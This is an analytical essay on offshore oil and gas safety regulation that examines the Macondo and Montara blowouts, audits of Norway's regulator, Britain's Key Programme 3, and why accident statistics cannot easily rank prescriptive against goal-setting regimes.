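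BP's stated reasons for wanting the plug deeper appear in BSEE's *APD Departures at the Macondo Well*, a list of the exceptions that MMS granted there. The company wanted to reduce the chance of damaging the sealing area for a lockdown sleeve, a part that holds the top of the steel lining in place. It added that the abandonment was only temporary and that it had made the plug longer, at 300 feet, to compensate for the added depth. A longer plug might seal better once it was in place, but it would not replace the weight of the mud that the crew had to remove first. A reviewer who understood this would have asked what would hold back the oil and gas until the plug was set.

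In another exception on the list, MMS allowed BP in May 2009 to postpone a weekly test of some of the valves that cut through pipe to seal the well in an emergency, if the test came due while drill pipe was in the way. Normally, tests could be no more than 14 days apart. The exception may have been reasonable, but an official still needed to know how a delay would affect the valves' reliability.

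The National Commission saw the plug approval as evidence of inadequate training. It thought MMS had also lacked the resources and political support to write the rules it needed. But it concluded that even with better rules, the agency would not have had people with the expertise to enforce them. It criticized both the regulations and the officials for not "asking the tough questions".

The 90-minute approval is less damning than it sounds, because an experienced drilling engineer might have seen the problem in ten minutes, and someone without that experience could have spent a week on the form and still approved it. The approval also only partly explains the blowout. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed.

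### Montara

The rules at Montara were goal-setting. On 21 August 2009, oil and gas began escaping from the H1 well in the Timor Sea, about 250 kilometres off north-western Australia. All 69 people on the platform and drilling rig got away safely, but the well flowed for just over ten weeks. The *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) put most of the blame on the operator, PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of a Thai oil company, but also found that the regulator had taken a "minimalist approach" to its job.

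The law required companies to follow "good oilfield practice", which it defined as practice generally accepted as good and safe. Each company wrote a management plan for its wells, including its own construction standards, and submitted the plan and its drilling programmes for approval. The federal minister had delegated these approvals to the Northern Territory's Department of Resources. Only one engineer there, Dominic Marozzi, was considered to have the skills to assess the applications. The director who signed the approvals lacked the technical background to question Marozzi's advice on wells.

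In March 2009 the company asked permission to leave H1 for several months. It wanted to back up the cement at the bottom of the well with metal caps at the top, instead of the cement plug it had originally proposed. The department gave preliminary approval in 30 minutes. Marozzi had first come across caps used this way only the month before, in an application for a neighbouring well. The department's file on that application held a one-page diagram, a letter from the company and a short memo recommending approval. It had no manufacturer's instructions, no comparison with a cement plug and nothing on how the company would test the caps.

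When Borthwick's staff asked the manufacturer, it told them that the caps were meant to protect screw threads from corrosion, not to serve as a barrier against a blowout, and that it knew of no test that could verify whether an installed cap would hold pressure. The department could have found this out before approving the caps, without needing a second expert.

In July the department took six days to approve a programme for drilling five wells in rotation. The programme left H1 open to the air for at least 36 hours, with only the cement at the bottom to hold back the oil. Borthwick thought this was plainly contrary to good practice, which called for at least two tested barriers. The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told him they would not have approved the programme.

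The crew returned in August to find that one of the two caps had never been fitted. They removed the other to clean corroded threads, and a manager decided not to put it back. The well blew out 15 hours later. The company should have told the department about these changes but did not, so the well was not being run as approved. The approved programme would itself have left the well relying on the same cement for more than twice as long. Borthwick nevertheless concluded that a blowout would have been unlikely if the company had followed its own standards, because it would then have pressure-tested the cement.

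The company's daily drilling reports, which it sent to the department, contained the evidence that the cement was bad, but Marozzi gave them only a fairly cursory look. He also told the inquiry that certain tests were the usual way of checking the cement, but those tests measure the strength of the surrounding rock. Months after the blowout, he still had not connected the cementing problems with the missing caps.

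The company's senior managers had not understood the reports either, so the case does not fit the usual picture of a company that knows something its regulator does not. Other people did understand this kind of hazard, since Borthwick described the problem as basic and the remedies as well known and cheap. Better disclosure would not have helped, because the department already had the reports and needed someone who could interpret them.

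Marozzi said that he lacked the time to monitor companies properly. But the Northern Territory told the inquiry that only one rig had been operating in the area, so he had been receiving one drilling report a day. It also understood that Victoria, whose regulator Borthwick considered more probing, employed just one drilling engineer and one reservoir engineer. If that is right, staff numbers alone do not explain the difference between the two regulators, and the officials' knowledge and whether they asked questions seem to have mattered more.

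The department also misunderstood what goal-setting rules required of it. Marozzi said good oilfield practice meant what industry generally accepts. This was close to the legal definition, but it gave him little basis for disagreeing with a company. Similarly, although companies needed insurance to cover the cost of a spill, he looked mainly at the size of the policy and generally let the operator decide whether the cover was adequate. Borthwick thought that the more freedom a company had to choose its methods, the more effort the regulator had to put into examining them.

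He still recommended keeping the goal-setting approach, but with some minimum standards, because he thought the "pendulum" had swung too far. The most important standard would require at least two tested barriers in a well whenever it was not producing. He wanted senior people from the operator and the rig owner to certify each barrier in writing, and the operator to send the certificate to the regulator within 24 hours. Even an inexperienced official can notice that a certificate is missing, though it would take more knowledge to notice that the company has certified a corrosion cap as a barrier.

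Penalties offered little protection. A breach of the main duties governing how companies worked carried a maximum fine of A$11,000, while a rig cost between $500,000 and $1 million a day. The company had estimated that using a cap instead of a cement plug would save US$50,000. The fine was too small to cancel out that saving, even if the regulator caught every breach. The government could also cancel a company's licence, but Borthwick expected it to do so only rarely.

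### The safety authority next door

Australia also had a specialist national regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA), which assessed safety cases and protected offshore workers. It had inspected the drilling rig at Montara four times since August 2007 without finding anything relevant, but had not inspected the platform, which had no living quarters and was not yet producing oil. NOPSA left regulation of the wells to the Northern Territory.

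A written agreement between the two bodies blurred this division. It made the department responsible for approving drilling programmes, but also said that NOPSA would review safety issues connected with well integrity and well control. In practice both treated the wells as the department's job, and Borthwick accepted that this was reasonable. But he was struck by how much better NOPSA's investigators understood wells than the department did when they questioned witnesses after the blowout. Australia therefore had expertise that might have helped, but the body that had it was not reviewing the applications.

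NOPSA told the inquiry that a better-resourced regulator would have made the blowout less likely, and that NOPSA should take over responsibility for wells. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but three other reports in the previous three years had recommended much the same. Borthwick went further and proposed a single national regulator for safety, wells and the environment. Australia has since combined these responsibilities in NOPSEMA.

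### The department's objections

The Northern Territory accepted much of the criticism when it saw the draft report. It agreed that its staff's skills fell short in some areas, that it should have asked for more information about the caps, and that it should not have approved the July programme. It had begun auditing staff skills, was using people from other states to review applications, and was looking for ways to pay specialists more.

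The department disagreed about the cause of its problems. It said it had enough posts and money, but that a worldwide shortage of petroleum engineers and the gap between public and private pay made it hard to attract and keep qualified people. Borthwick pointed out that the territory collected an average of about A$2.2 million a year in fees from the offshore industry, excluding one exceptional year, and budgeted about A$0.9 million a year for regulating it. He also doubted that higher pay would be enough, given how poorly some of the company's own well-paid staff had understood the basics.

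The department also argued that it could not reasonably have discovered the two direct causes, the botched cement job and the failure to put the cap back. This is less convincing for the cement than for the cap, because the drilling reports showed that something had gone wrong with the cement, while the company never reported leaving the cap off.

The department also objected on grounds of fairness. It said that the rig manager, who dealt with the company every day, had also thought the company's people competent. Federal officials had audited the department since at least 2003 and had generally found its staff competent and its administration reliable. The department asked Borthwick to remove some of his more colourful language, including "with considerable alarm", which it thought had only a "theatrical effect". He made several of the requested changes but kept the word "alarm".

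### Promoting an industry and policing it

All three regulators belonged to bodies that also had an interest in oil production. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for developing the North Sea. MMS leased the seabed and collected the government's revenue from it. The Northern Territory's department had to both encourage petroleum development and decide whether companies' wells were safe.

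A regulator that must also make sure oil and gas bring in enough public money may be reluctant to delay a project. The environmental group WWF-Australia told the Montara inquiry that this second duty makes it harder to refuse a permit. A company can add to the pressure by applying at the last moment, when every day of waiting costs it hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The inquiries found less direct evidence than one might expect that regulators favoured production over safety. Wakeham told the House that Cullen had found no evidence that the Department of Energy put production before safety. At Macondo, the Commission's lawyers, Bartlit, Sankar and Grimsley, looked for signs that ethical lapses at MMS had helped to cause the blowout and found none. *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (offshoreenergy, 2011) describes this result as overlooked. But officials can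 favour production without doing anything unethical, for example by treating speed as part of good service.

Montara is the clearest evidence of a regulator being too close to a company. Two weeks after the blowout, Marozzi wrote in an internal email that "maybe we do get a little lax here" because the department had such an open relationship with the company's key people. The email shows misplaced trust, but not that the department's interest in production caused it. A lack of expertise could have produced the same closeness, since an official who cannot check what a company says has to rely on trust to some extent.

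Regulators disagreed about whether to attend companies' planning meetings. Western Australia sent its staff, who could hear engineers discuss the risks of a well. NOPSA objected that officials who help to shape a proposal cannot then judge it independently, and that the meetings would use up scarce staff time. Borthwick favoured attending selected meetings. He had watched the company's managers give evidence and thought that hearing them talk about their work would reveal weaknesses that written plans did not show. Officials would still need to know enough to recognise a poor answer.

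Governments have generally responded by separating the two roles. Britain moved offshore safety to the HSE, Norway split its safety regulator from its petroleum directorate in 2004, and the United States broke up MMS after Macondo. The American merger of July 2026 put leasing and safety enforcement back in one agency. Separation removes one reason for leniency, but it does not give the regulator more engineers. The HSE's new division also needed more than a hundred additional staff in its first year.

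### What inquiries cannot show

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries mostly examine regulators of companies that have had one. Suppose nine out of ten offshore regulators are short of specialists, and this makes no difference to safety. Inquiries into three unrelated accidents would still find a shortage at all three regulators 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To show that the shortage matters, someone would also have to count the understaffed regulators whose companies had no accident and the well-staffed ones whose companies did.

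Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. The officials in Victoria and Western Australia told the inquiry that they would have rejected the Montara programme, but by then the well had blown out. Nobody tested whether they could pick out the same application, unlabelled, from among a dozen sound ones. The federal auditors reviewed the same Northern Territory department before anyone knew that it had approved a dangerous programme, and they praised its administration. They may have missed the problem because they were checking whether the files were in order.

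The question an inquiry is asked to answer can push it in the same direction. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) began less than a month after Macondo, when the interior secretary asked for an investigation into whether MMS's policies or practices were deficient. Investigators with that task have little reason to record risky requests that officials turned down.

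Inquiries are more reliable on how a particular decision was made than on how often such decisions go wrong. The one-page diagram in the Montara file is good evidence of how the well was approved, regardless of what happened later, because anyone could have seen on the day of the approval that it did not show whether the caps would work. But it does not show how many wells that never leaked had equally thin files.

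## What audits found in working goal-setting regimes

State auditors can examine a regulator's files without waiting for a disaster, even when most people consider the regulator good at its job. Their findings are therefore a useful check on the accident inquiries. A lack of expertise could explain the Northern Territory's mistakes at Montara, because it relied on one engineer to assess wells. Norway's offshore regulator has many specialists, and both companies and unions think well of it. Yet Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), which audits the government for parliament, found that in the cases it examined the regulator had only a limited effect on how companies managed safety.

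### Norway's trust-based model

Norwegians call their system trust-based. Companies alone are responsible for operating safely. The regulator, now called Havtil for short, mostly checks whether they have a sound system for managing risk, and it generally takes their word that they have corrected the problems it finds. Ole Andreas Engen, a University of Stavanger professor who led official reviews of the system in 2013 and 2017, defends it in Havtil's *Balancing trust and authority*. He argues that checking every valve on every platform would take far more government staff and would shift the blame for accidents from the companies to the officials who had approved the equipment. But he also says the system depends entirely on companies following the rules.

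Unions are the third party to the arrangement. They meet employers and officials in standing bodies such as the Safety Forum, and workers' safety representatives talk to inspectors without a company observer present. This gives the regulator a source of information that management does not control.

The regulator had 161 employees in 2010. According to its director (Knudsen, 2025), the industry it oversees has 62 fixed and 40 mobile offshore facilities, 371 installations on the seabed, seven onshore plants and 25,000 offshore workers. Officials therefore cannot check much of the equipment themselves.

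### How the auditors worked

The Office of the Auditor General's audit covered 2013 to 2017. Its staff searched the regulator's archive, interviewed officials, companies, unions and police, and built a database of 582 reports on audits and verifications. They also read 95 files on how the regulator handled "reports of concern", warnings from workers, unions and others. Two professors, one from an institute of maritime law and one in marine technology, advised them.

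The auditors then studied four sites in detail: the Goliat platform, the Songa Endurance drilling rig, and the onshore plants at Mongstad and Nyhamna. The labour minister objected that these projects were unusually demanding and did not represent the regulator's work as a whole. The auditors replied that they had chosen sites that needed close attention, and that the regulator had followed these sites more closely than usual. The cases therefore show how supervision worked where the regulator paid extra attention, but not how often it fails across the industry.

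### Goliat

Goliat is a floating oil platform in the Barents Sea, run at the time by Eni Norge, a subsidiary of the Italian company Eni. Its designers enclosed the processing equipment to protect it from the cold. Leaking gas would collect inside instead of blowing away, so ignition source control (making sure no motor or cable could produce a spark) was vital.

The regulator had little experience of such a design, so it hired a consultant to prepare a course on Arctic conditions, brought in outside specialists in fire and explosions, and consulted Shell. The regulator's inspectors found problems with ignition sources in 2012, 2013 and 2014, before the platform left its South Korean shipyard.

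Eni applied in February 2015 for consent to start using the platform. The workers' safety representatives attached a statement warning that Eni's records listed jobs as finished when they were not. In June, inspectors found that Eni had marked breaches in its lifting and storage arrangements as corrected without correcting them. An audit of the electrical systems in September found nine breaches, and the inspectors concluded that Eni did not know how much work was left.

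In December the regulator asked Eni for documents showing that it had tested all the safety systems, including ignition source control, and that they worked. Eni replied in January 2016 with a plan for the remaining work. The regulator gave its consent on 19 January, on condition that Eni carried out the plan and that Equinor, which owned a share of the field, checked whether the platform was ready.

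Equinor completed its report on 12 February. It found a lot of work outstanding, and people at Eni disagreed about how much of the work on ignition sources was done. The regulator did not ask for the report. On 11 March both companies wrote to say that Goliat was ready, and it began producing oil the next day. By the official opening on 18 April, a gas leak had stopped production.

The regulator issued four orders to Eni between February 2016 and January 2017, on subjects ranging from lifting equipment to emergency power. In September 2017, after further warnings about the electrical system, its inspectors went back and again found that Eni did not have ignition sources under control. Production had already stopped for planned maintenance. In October the regulator received a report that Eni planned to restart over the objections of its own safety staff. It banned Eni from restarting until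 the company had surveyed the electric motors and reduced the risk. This time inspectors went aboard to check the work, and production resumed in December.

According to the files, the regulator knew by June 2015 that Eni's records of completed work were unreliable, but nine months later it accepted a letter from Eni as evidence that the work was complete. This is hard to reconcile with what Eni, Equinor and the safety representatives all told the Office of the Auditor General, that the consent had been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

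The auditors also compared inspection methods at Goliat. Between the start of construction and the start of production, the regulator carried out 17 audits and similar reviews, 11 of which included a physical check on the platform or in the shipyard. Inspectors found an average of three breaches in reviews with a physical check and 0.5 in those that relied on documents and interviews. Part of the gap probably reflects the subjects they chose, because a badly placed crane is easier to see than a poor management plan. But the six reviews without a physical check found only about three breaches in total, although the platform had dozens.

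### Mongstad

Mongstad is an oil refinery and terminal run by Equinor, which was called Statoil until 2018. On 25 October 2016 an operator turned a valve on a pressurised pipe that had rusted through under its insulation. The pipe broke off, releasing a cloud of hydrogen-rich gas. The gas did not catch fire, but Equinor gave the leak its highest severity rating because it could have killed people.

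Corrosion under insulation was a known problem at the plant. It had caused a powerful steam leak in 2012, after which the regulator found three breaches of the rules. Equinor described its corrective measures in a letter in April 2013, and the regulator closed the case that September based on that letter. Equinor did not mention in the letter that it had cut the maintenance budget in 2010, 2011 and 2012 without analysing the risks.

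In January 2016, nine months before the pipe broke, the regulator audited Mongstad's maintenance, with corrosion under insulation as a specific topic. Its staff noted that leaks had risen sharply and that corrosion under insulation caused about half of them. But they reviewed only the company's systems and inspected no pipes. They recorded no breaches and two "improvement points", the regulator's term for weaknesses that it lacks the evidence to call breaches.

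Equinor's own investigation found that nobody had maintained that end of the pipe since 1983. Under the company's plan, by 2014 it should have inspected or maintained all pipes that could corrode, but it had reached only 45% of them. Equinor also knew more about the problem than it had told the regulator in January.

The regulator conceded that it should have gone to Mongstad earlier and done more physical checks, though it doubted that finding breaches would necessarily have prevented the leak. That doubt is reasonable for the pipe that leaked, since a few inspectors sampling a large refinery could easily have missed it. They had a much better chance of discovering that the company was behind on more than half of its planned inspections, by asking how many pipes it had inspected and stripping the insulation from a few to check the answer.

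### Songa Endurance

Ten days before the Mongstad leak, gas burst out of an Equinor well on the Troll field while the crew of the Songa Endurance rig prepared it for abandonment. The gas threw equipment weighing two to three tonnes across the drill floor and drove liquid to the top of the derrick, about 50 metres up. The crew closed the well within about a minute and nobody was hurt, but stabilising the well took 11 days.

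Equinor's original plan called for a plug deep in the well. To save 12 hours, its engineers decided to rely instead on valves already in the production pipe. They did not analyse the risk of the change, and the valves opened.

At Macondo and Montara, officials approved the particular change that made the well dangerous. In Norway, no official was asked to approve such a change. In December 2015, the regulator had given Equinor consent to use the rig on the Troll field until December 2023, and that consent covered the general programme rather than each well. The regulator never received the plan for the well, so an expert there could not have objected to it.

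The Office of the Auditor General criticised the regulator for not doing enough to check whether Equinor had learned from serious incidents. The company had had five since 2004 with similar underlying causes, including poor planning and a poor understanding of risk. After three of them, in 2010, 2012 and 2016, the regulator ordered Equinor to find out why its earlier improvements had not worked.

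The regulator answered that almost any investigation of a well incident will find causes like these. The objection is fair, because "poor planning" is broad enough to fit very different accidents. Equinor also complained that the orders were so general that it struggled to work out what to do. A regulator that sets goals may be reluctant to prescribe a remedy, but if it orders a company to learn from its mistakes, people can't easily tell whether the company has obeyed.

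### Expertise, verification or willingness to punish

At both Goliat and Mongstad, the regulator failed to find out whether the company had done what it promised. Lack of expertise explains little of what went wrong at Goliat, where inspectors identified the ignition problem in four successive years before the platform started up. At Mongstad, the regulator understood the type of corrosion well enough to audit the company's plans for it.

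Cyber security is a partial exception. In 2014 an employee of an Indian contractor restarted a computer server at Mongstad while a tanker was loading petrol, and the crew had to finish mixing the cargo by hand. Equinor's internal study found that two protective barriers had been breached, two were missing and one was weak. The regulator took up the case in 2016, after journalists reported it, and had the study when it audited the company. It concluded that Equinor had handled the incident well and recorded one improvement point, about the duty to notify. It regarded the affected systems as administrative and outside its responsibility. Two unions disagreed, and unions also told the auditors that the regulator lacked capacity and competence in information technology. The regulator may have defined its responsibility partly by what its staff knew.

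The regulator's routines made verification harder. It gave nearly three months' notice of one audit of Equinor and the owner of Songa Endurance, and it encouraged companies to appoint an observer to sit in on interviews. Some unions said that workers did not always dare to speak openly in front of an observer. In five years the regulator carried out two unannounced audits, both about pay and working conditions. Some notice is unavoidable offshore, because inspectors need helicopter seats and beds to visit a platform, but that does not apply to a refinery on land.

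The figures show its reluctance to punish just as clearly. Between 2013 and 2017 the regulator recorded 1,268 breaches and issued 25 orders, or about one order for every 50 breaches. (The government's white paper gives a higher number of orders for 2017, so the true total may be slightly larger.) It suspended operations once, at Goliat. It had never used one-off penalties for breaking the rules, or coercive fines, which pressure a company to obey an order after it misses the deadline. It had also never reported a company to the police, although prosecutors had asked it in 2014 to start doing so. Prosecutors had issued about 60 fines on the Norwegian shelf since 1986, all in cases that reached them by other routes.

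The regulator argued that one-off penalties meant little to companies with such large cash flows. The legal maximum was 15 times the base rate of the public pension, or about 1.4 million kroner in 2017. The Songa Endurance incident had cost about 132 million kroner by the time Equinor investigated it. A production ban is much more powerful. Goliat was designed to produce 100,000 barrels a day, so at $50 a barrel each lost day would cost $5 million in sales.

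Engen doubts that harsher treatment would automatically make companies safer, because they might come to treat orders as routine. He still thinks the regulator could have been firmer and should have shown "some muscle". There was little danger here of punishing a company that had complied, because an electrician could check whether Eni had finished a job it had marked as complete.

Verification seems to have been the more basic problem. If officials believe a company's letter saying it has fixed a breach, they have no reason to punish the company. Checking a repair also takes less expertise than judging a new design, so a regulator with few specialists could do more checking. But verification alone would not have been enough at Goliat. Inspectors went aboard in 2015 and found that Eni's records were false, and the regulator still let production begin.

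### The regulator's reply and what changed

The Office of the Auditor General asked for more checks on whether companies had corrected breaches and obeyed orders, and for tougher sanctions where they had not. It did not recommend abandoning the trust-based model. It found that the regulator generally handled incidents and reports of concern well but often failed to document what it had done. It noted that safety in the Norwegian industry had improved over many years.

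Anne Myhrvold, the regulator's director general at the time, responded in Havtil's *Honestly speaking*. She said the selected cases were not necessarily representative, but the regulator would not waste energy arguing about them. She denied that it had been naive, arguing that the Norwegian model would collapse if officials could not rely on companies. She described Goliat as a rare exception, but said the regulator now demanded better documentation when companies reported a breach as corrected, and would do its own verification "where necessary".

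Some of this had begun before the audit came out. Inspectors visited the Songa Endurance rig in September 2017 and found more awareness of well control but also four new breaches. They returned to Mongstad in June 2017 and January 2018. By then Equinor was doing or planning three to four times as much maintenance on the outside of its pipes as in earlier years. Equinor had some reservations about the closer attention and warned that it could blur who was responsible for running the plant.

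It is harder to tell whether the changes lasted. The ministry later commissioned Safetec's *Evaluering av Petroleumstilsynet*, which assessed the regulator against the government's 2018 white paper calling for it to be "strong and clear". The consultants drew heavily on information from the regulator itself. The regulator also pays for surveys of its users, most recently Marti and Høgestøl's *Havindustritilsynets brukerundersøkelser* (2026). Surveys can show whether companies find audits useful, but a company has little reason to report that an audit changed nothing, and the auditors had criticised the ministry for judging the regulator's effectiveness by what companies said about it.

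A more direct test would be to revisit a random sample of breaches that companies had reported as corrected and publish the share that had actually been corrected. Maintenance would be a good place to start, because Havtil's annual report, *Årsrapport 2024*, records a growing backlog of corrective maintenance.

### Britain's Key Programme 3

In Key Programme 3, which ran from 2004 to 2007, Britain's regulator, the HSE, inspected nearly 100 offshore installations to see how well companies maintained the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. The HSE had accepted safety cases for all of them.

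HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes inspections by teams of three, usually two specialists from different disciplines and one general inspector. Each team put a standard set of questions to the company and graded each topic red, amber or green. The teams also graded the physical condition of the plant and tests of individual items, such as the valves that shut off the flow of oil and gas in an emergency. A committee then reviewed the reports and gave each platform one overall grade for each topic.

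More than half of the installations were in poor physical condition, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure*. The HSE called some maintenance backlogs "unacceptable" and threatened companies with closure or prosecution. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine work, about a year's work for 14 people. Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007) reports that the HSE also blamed senior managers for giving maintenance too little priority.

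The HSE targeted its inspections, so the installations behind these figures may have been worse than average. A platform can also be rusty and still have shutdown valves that pass their tests. But the inspectors also found that companies did not understand well how barriers control major hazards, or how the decay of equipment not classed as safety-critical could contribute to a major accident, according to Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Barriers are central to a safety case, and these companies had been writing safety cases for more than a decade.

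The HSE may have been right to accept each of those cases. A reviewer can confirm that a platform would be safe if its gas detectors, valves and fire pumps worked, but someone has to keep them working for the next 20 years. The regulator therefore has to keep inspecting platforms long after it accepts their safety cases, and the work grows as the platforms age. When the HSE followed up in 2009, it found good progress but said companies needed to do more to sustain it. That progress suggests the inspections had an effect, perhaps helped by publicity and the threat of prosecution.

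### The dispute over safety cases

The British industry's trade association, OGUK (2012), told American investigators that the safety case rules had "undoubtedly transformed" how companies managed major hazards. Paterson's history of the British rules supports a more limited defence, that officials would again struggle to keep up with the technology if detailed rules returned.

In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), the American law professor Rena Steinzor opposed importing the system to the United States. She objected that the public could not read the safety cases, and that reviewing them properly would take far more money and expertise than American regulators could count on.

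Key Programme 3 provides evidence for both sides. The HSE had enough specialists to find the problem and enough authority to make companies act, as defenders of the system would hope. But by then, much of the industry's equipment had deteriorated under accepted safety cases. Steinzor's objection about money is the stronger of her two, because the Norwegian regulator also often relied on documents when it needed to send people. However, this is not an argument for detailed rules, because enforcing those also requires someone to visit the platform. Publishing safety cases would let outside engineers criticise the reasoning, but they could not tell from the document whether a pipe had rusted.

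### The Northern Endeavour

The Northern Endeavour, an ageing production vessel in the Timor Sea, was a test of whether Australia's single national regulator, NOPSEMA, had solved the problem seen at Montara. The oil company Woodside sold the vessel in 2016 to Northern Oil and Gas Australia, a small new company.

In July 2019 NOPSEMA banned the vessel from producing oil because corrosion had made it dangerous. The reform worked in the sense that inspectors recognised the hazard and acted on it. But corrosion on this scale takes years to develop, so there was time to force repairs before stopping production became the only safe choice.

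The ban also cut off the owner's income. The company went into administration in September 2019 and later into liquidation, leaving the government to look after the vessel and arrange its removal. The government asked Steve Walker, a former head of the HSE's offshore division, to review the events. In 2021 parliament passed a law that gave officials more control over who could take over an offshore licence and let them make former owners pay for cleaning up. Besides engineers who can judge when production should stop, a regulator needs people who can assess a company's finances, because a company without money can't repair its equipment or pay a fine.

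## What accident statistics and field experiments can show

Investigators and auditors usually examine one regulator at a time, so their reports cannot show whether countries with goal-setting rules have fewer accidents. The obvious test is to compare accident rates across countries, and after Macondo that comparison seemed to favour goal-setting.

The National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Because many of the same companies operated in both places, the Commission thought the difference came from each place's culture and regulation rather than the nature of the work. The size of the gap varied by data source. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011), the American rate was five times Europe's in the drilling contractors'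 data, and the North American rate was nearly four times Europe's in the oil producers' data. In 2007–2009 data from the International Regulators' Forum (IRF), a group of national offshore safety regulators, the American rate was eight times Europe's.

More recent figures look quite different. These are for 2023, from IRF (2025):

| | Hours worked (millions) | Deaths | Major injuries per million hours | Major gas releases | Significant gas releases |
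|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 10.8 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 6 |
| Britain | 43.9 | 1 | not available | 0 | 17 |
| Norway | 41.7 | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 72.4 | 0 | 0.44 | not available | not available |

The United States, where most rules are still prescriptive, had no deaths and a lower rate of major injuries than Norway. But figures for a single year are weak evidence. Australia's death rate was four times Britain's, although each country had one death. American deaths rose from one in 2018 to six in 2019, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), without any comparable change in the type of regulation. Britain had a safety-case regime throughout 2008/09 and 2009/10, but its offshore industry's rate of major injuries rose from 106.3 to 188 per 100,000 between those years, according to Hazards, a British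 campaign magazine on workers' safety.

Averages over a decade are steadier. In *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, Vinnem (2023) compared IRF members from 2010 to 2020. Among countries that had reported any deaths, Norway had by far the lowest death rate, but it also had the highest rate of severe injuries. Norway and Britain had the fewest gas leaks relative to production and hours worked. Canada, Denmark and Brazil had the most, leaving aside Mexico, which seemed to count leaks differently.

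Norway's low death and leak rates are probably the best statistical evidence for goal-setting. But Canada and Denmark were at the high end of the leak ranking, even though the National Academies list Canada and the North Sea countries together as places where regulators prefer management-based rules. Vinnem credits Norway's strict regulation, which he describes as combining goal-setting with minimum prescriptive requirements. Norway also has a strong law on working conditions and keeps rescue and medical resources offshore. The accident figures cannot show which of these explains Norway's low rates.

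### Differences between the countries

The regulators have agreed on common definitions, but IRF's *Country Performance* does not guarantee that the data are accurate or complete. Mexico reported 14 deaths in 2023 but no hours worked, and the published total of two deaths for all the countries excludes those 14. Vinnem notes that Mexico's figures for 2007 also omitted the 22 people who died while evacuating the Usumacinta rig.

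Helicopters are a larger omission. The forum does not count helicopter crashes away from the immediate area of an offshore installation, according to Bud's Offshore Energy (2023), a blog on offshore safety. Vinnem estimates that helicopter accidents account for about half of offshore workers' risk of death worldwide. A comparison that leaves out these accidents may still help in judging a platform's regulator, but it does not show how dangerous offshore work is.

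The results also depend on how analysts adjust for the size of each industry. Denmark had five significant gas releases in 2023 and Norway had two. Per unit of gas produced, Denmark's rate was about 230 times Norway's, because Denmark produced very little gas that year. Per hour worked, it was about 16 times Norway's. Neither measure is obviously right, since the number of leaks probably depends more on the number of pipes and valves than on production or hours worked.

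American and Norwegian platforms differ greatly. The IRF figures for 2023 work out at about 44,000 hours of work per installation in the United States and 515,000 in Norway. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that the Gulf of Mexico has many small installations, much more frequent transfers of workers between them and heavier boat traffic, all of which can cause accidents regardless of the type of rule. The weather also differs, with hurricanes in the Gulf and long winters in the northern North Sea.

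Accident rates also depend on the age and ownership of platforms. The National Academies found that production platforms in the shallower parts of the Gulf were on average almost 38 years old at the start of 2022, compared with 21 years for those in deeper water. Smaller companies with less money often run the older platforms. A country's accident rate can therefore change when companies scrap old platforms or sell them to owners with less money, even if its regulator changes nothing.

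Unions take a larger part in regulation in Norway than in the United States. Langøy and Braut (2022), in *A Novel Model for Risk Regulations in the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, argue that goal-setting suits Norway and prescriptive rules suit the United States because companies and regulators trust each other more in Norway. They took their measure of trust from a general index of legal certainty in each country, not from a survey of the offshore industry. They also assumed that companies had the same expertise and intentions in both countries.

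The hardest difference between countries to control for is the expertise of their regulators. Britain adopted safety cases and more than doubled the staff of its new offshore safety division at almost the same time. Norway also has both goal-setting rules and many specialists. If these countries are safer, the statistics cannot show whether the reason is the rules, the specialists or the combination. The data therefore lack the comparison a government would need to judge whether adopting the rules without hiring the specialists would improve safety.

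In 2018 the Transportation Research Board concluded that claims about the merits of different types of regulation were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking. In 2023 the National Academies were more favourable to management-based rules, concluding that they encourage companies to deal with risks across a whole operation, which prescriptive rules about individual components do not. But the National Academies were making a judgement about incentives, which assumed that the industry and the regulator would apply the rules as intended, and they did not measure whether major accidents fell.

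### Why rare disasters cannot rank regimes

Better data would help with some of these problems, but major accidents would still be too rare for a useful comparison. Suppose a country has one every 20 years on average. If accidents happen independently and the risk stays constant, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10/20), or about 61%. If better regulation halved the risk, the chance would be e^(−10/40), or about 78%.

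Ten years without an accident are likely whether the new rules halved the risk (78%) or did nothing (61%). Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after ten such years, put the chance that the rules had worked at only 56% (78 ÷ (78 + 61)). Reaching 95% would take about 118 years without an accident.

Comparing two countries directly is not much better. If they have these two levels of risk, the safer one will have fewer major accidents over a decade only about a third of the time. Just over half the time, they will have the same number, usually zero. About one time in seven, the safer country will have more accidents, and its regulator will look worse.

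The Transportation Research Board warned against taking a long period without a major accident as proof that regulation works, or a single disaster as proof that it has failed. Before the Macondo blowout, many observers thought American offshore regulation was working well. Weeks before the blowout, President Obama said that advances in technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

Norway's long record without a deadly major accident on an offshore installation is more informative, but not by much. Vinnem dates the last one to 1985. If such accidents happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of having none from 1986 to 2021 would be about 17%. At once every 40 years, it would be 41%. The record is therefore about two and a half times as likely at the lower rate. It also depends on counting only deadly accidents, which leaves out major ones such as the 2004 gas blowout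 under the Snorre A platform. Vinnem concludes that statistics cannot be used to predict how often major accidents will happen in Norway.

### Injuries and near misses

Injury rates are a poor substitute for data on major accidents. Injuries are common enough to count, and companies have recorded them for decades, but most have little to do with explosions or blowouts. In 2021, the American regulator recorded 164 offshore injuries and four losses of well control. If companies had become twice as likely to lose control of a well, the injury rate would barely have changed.

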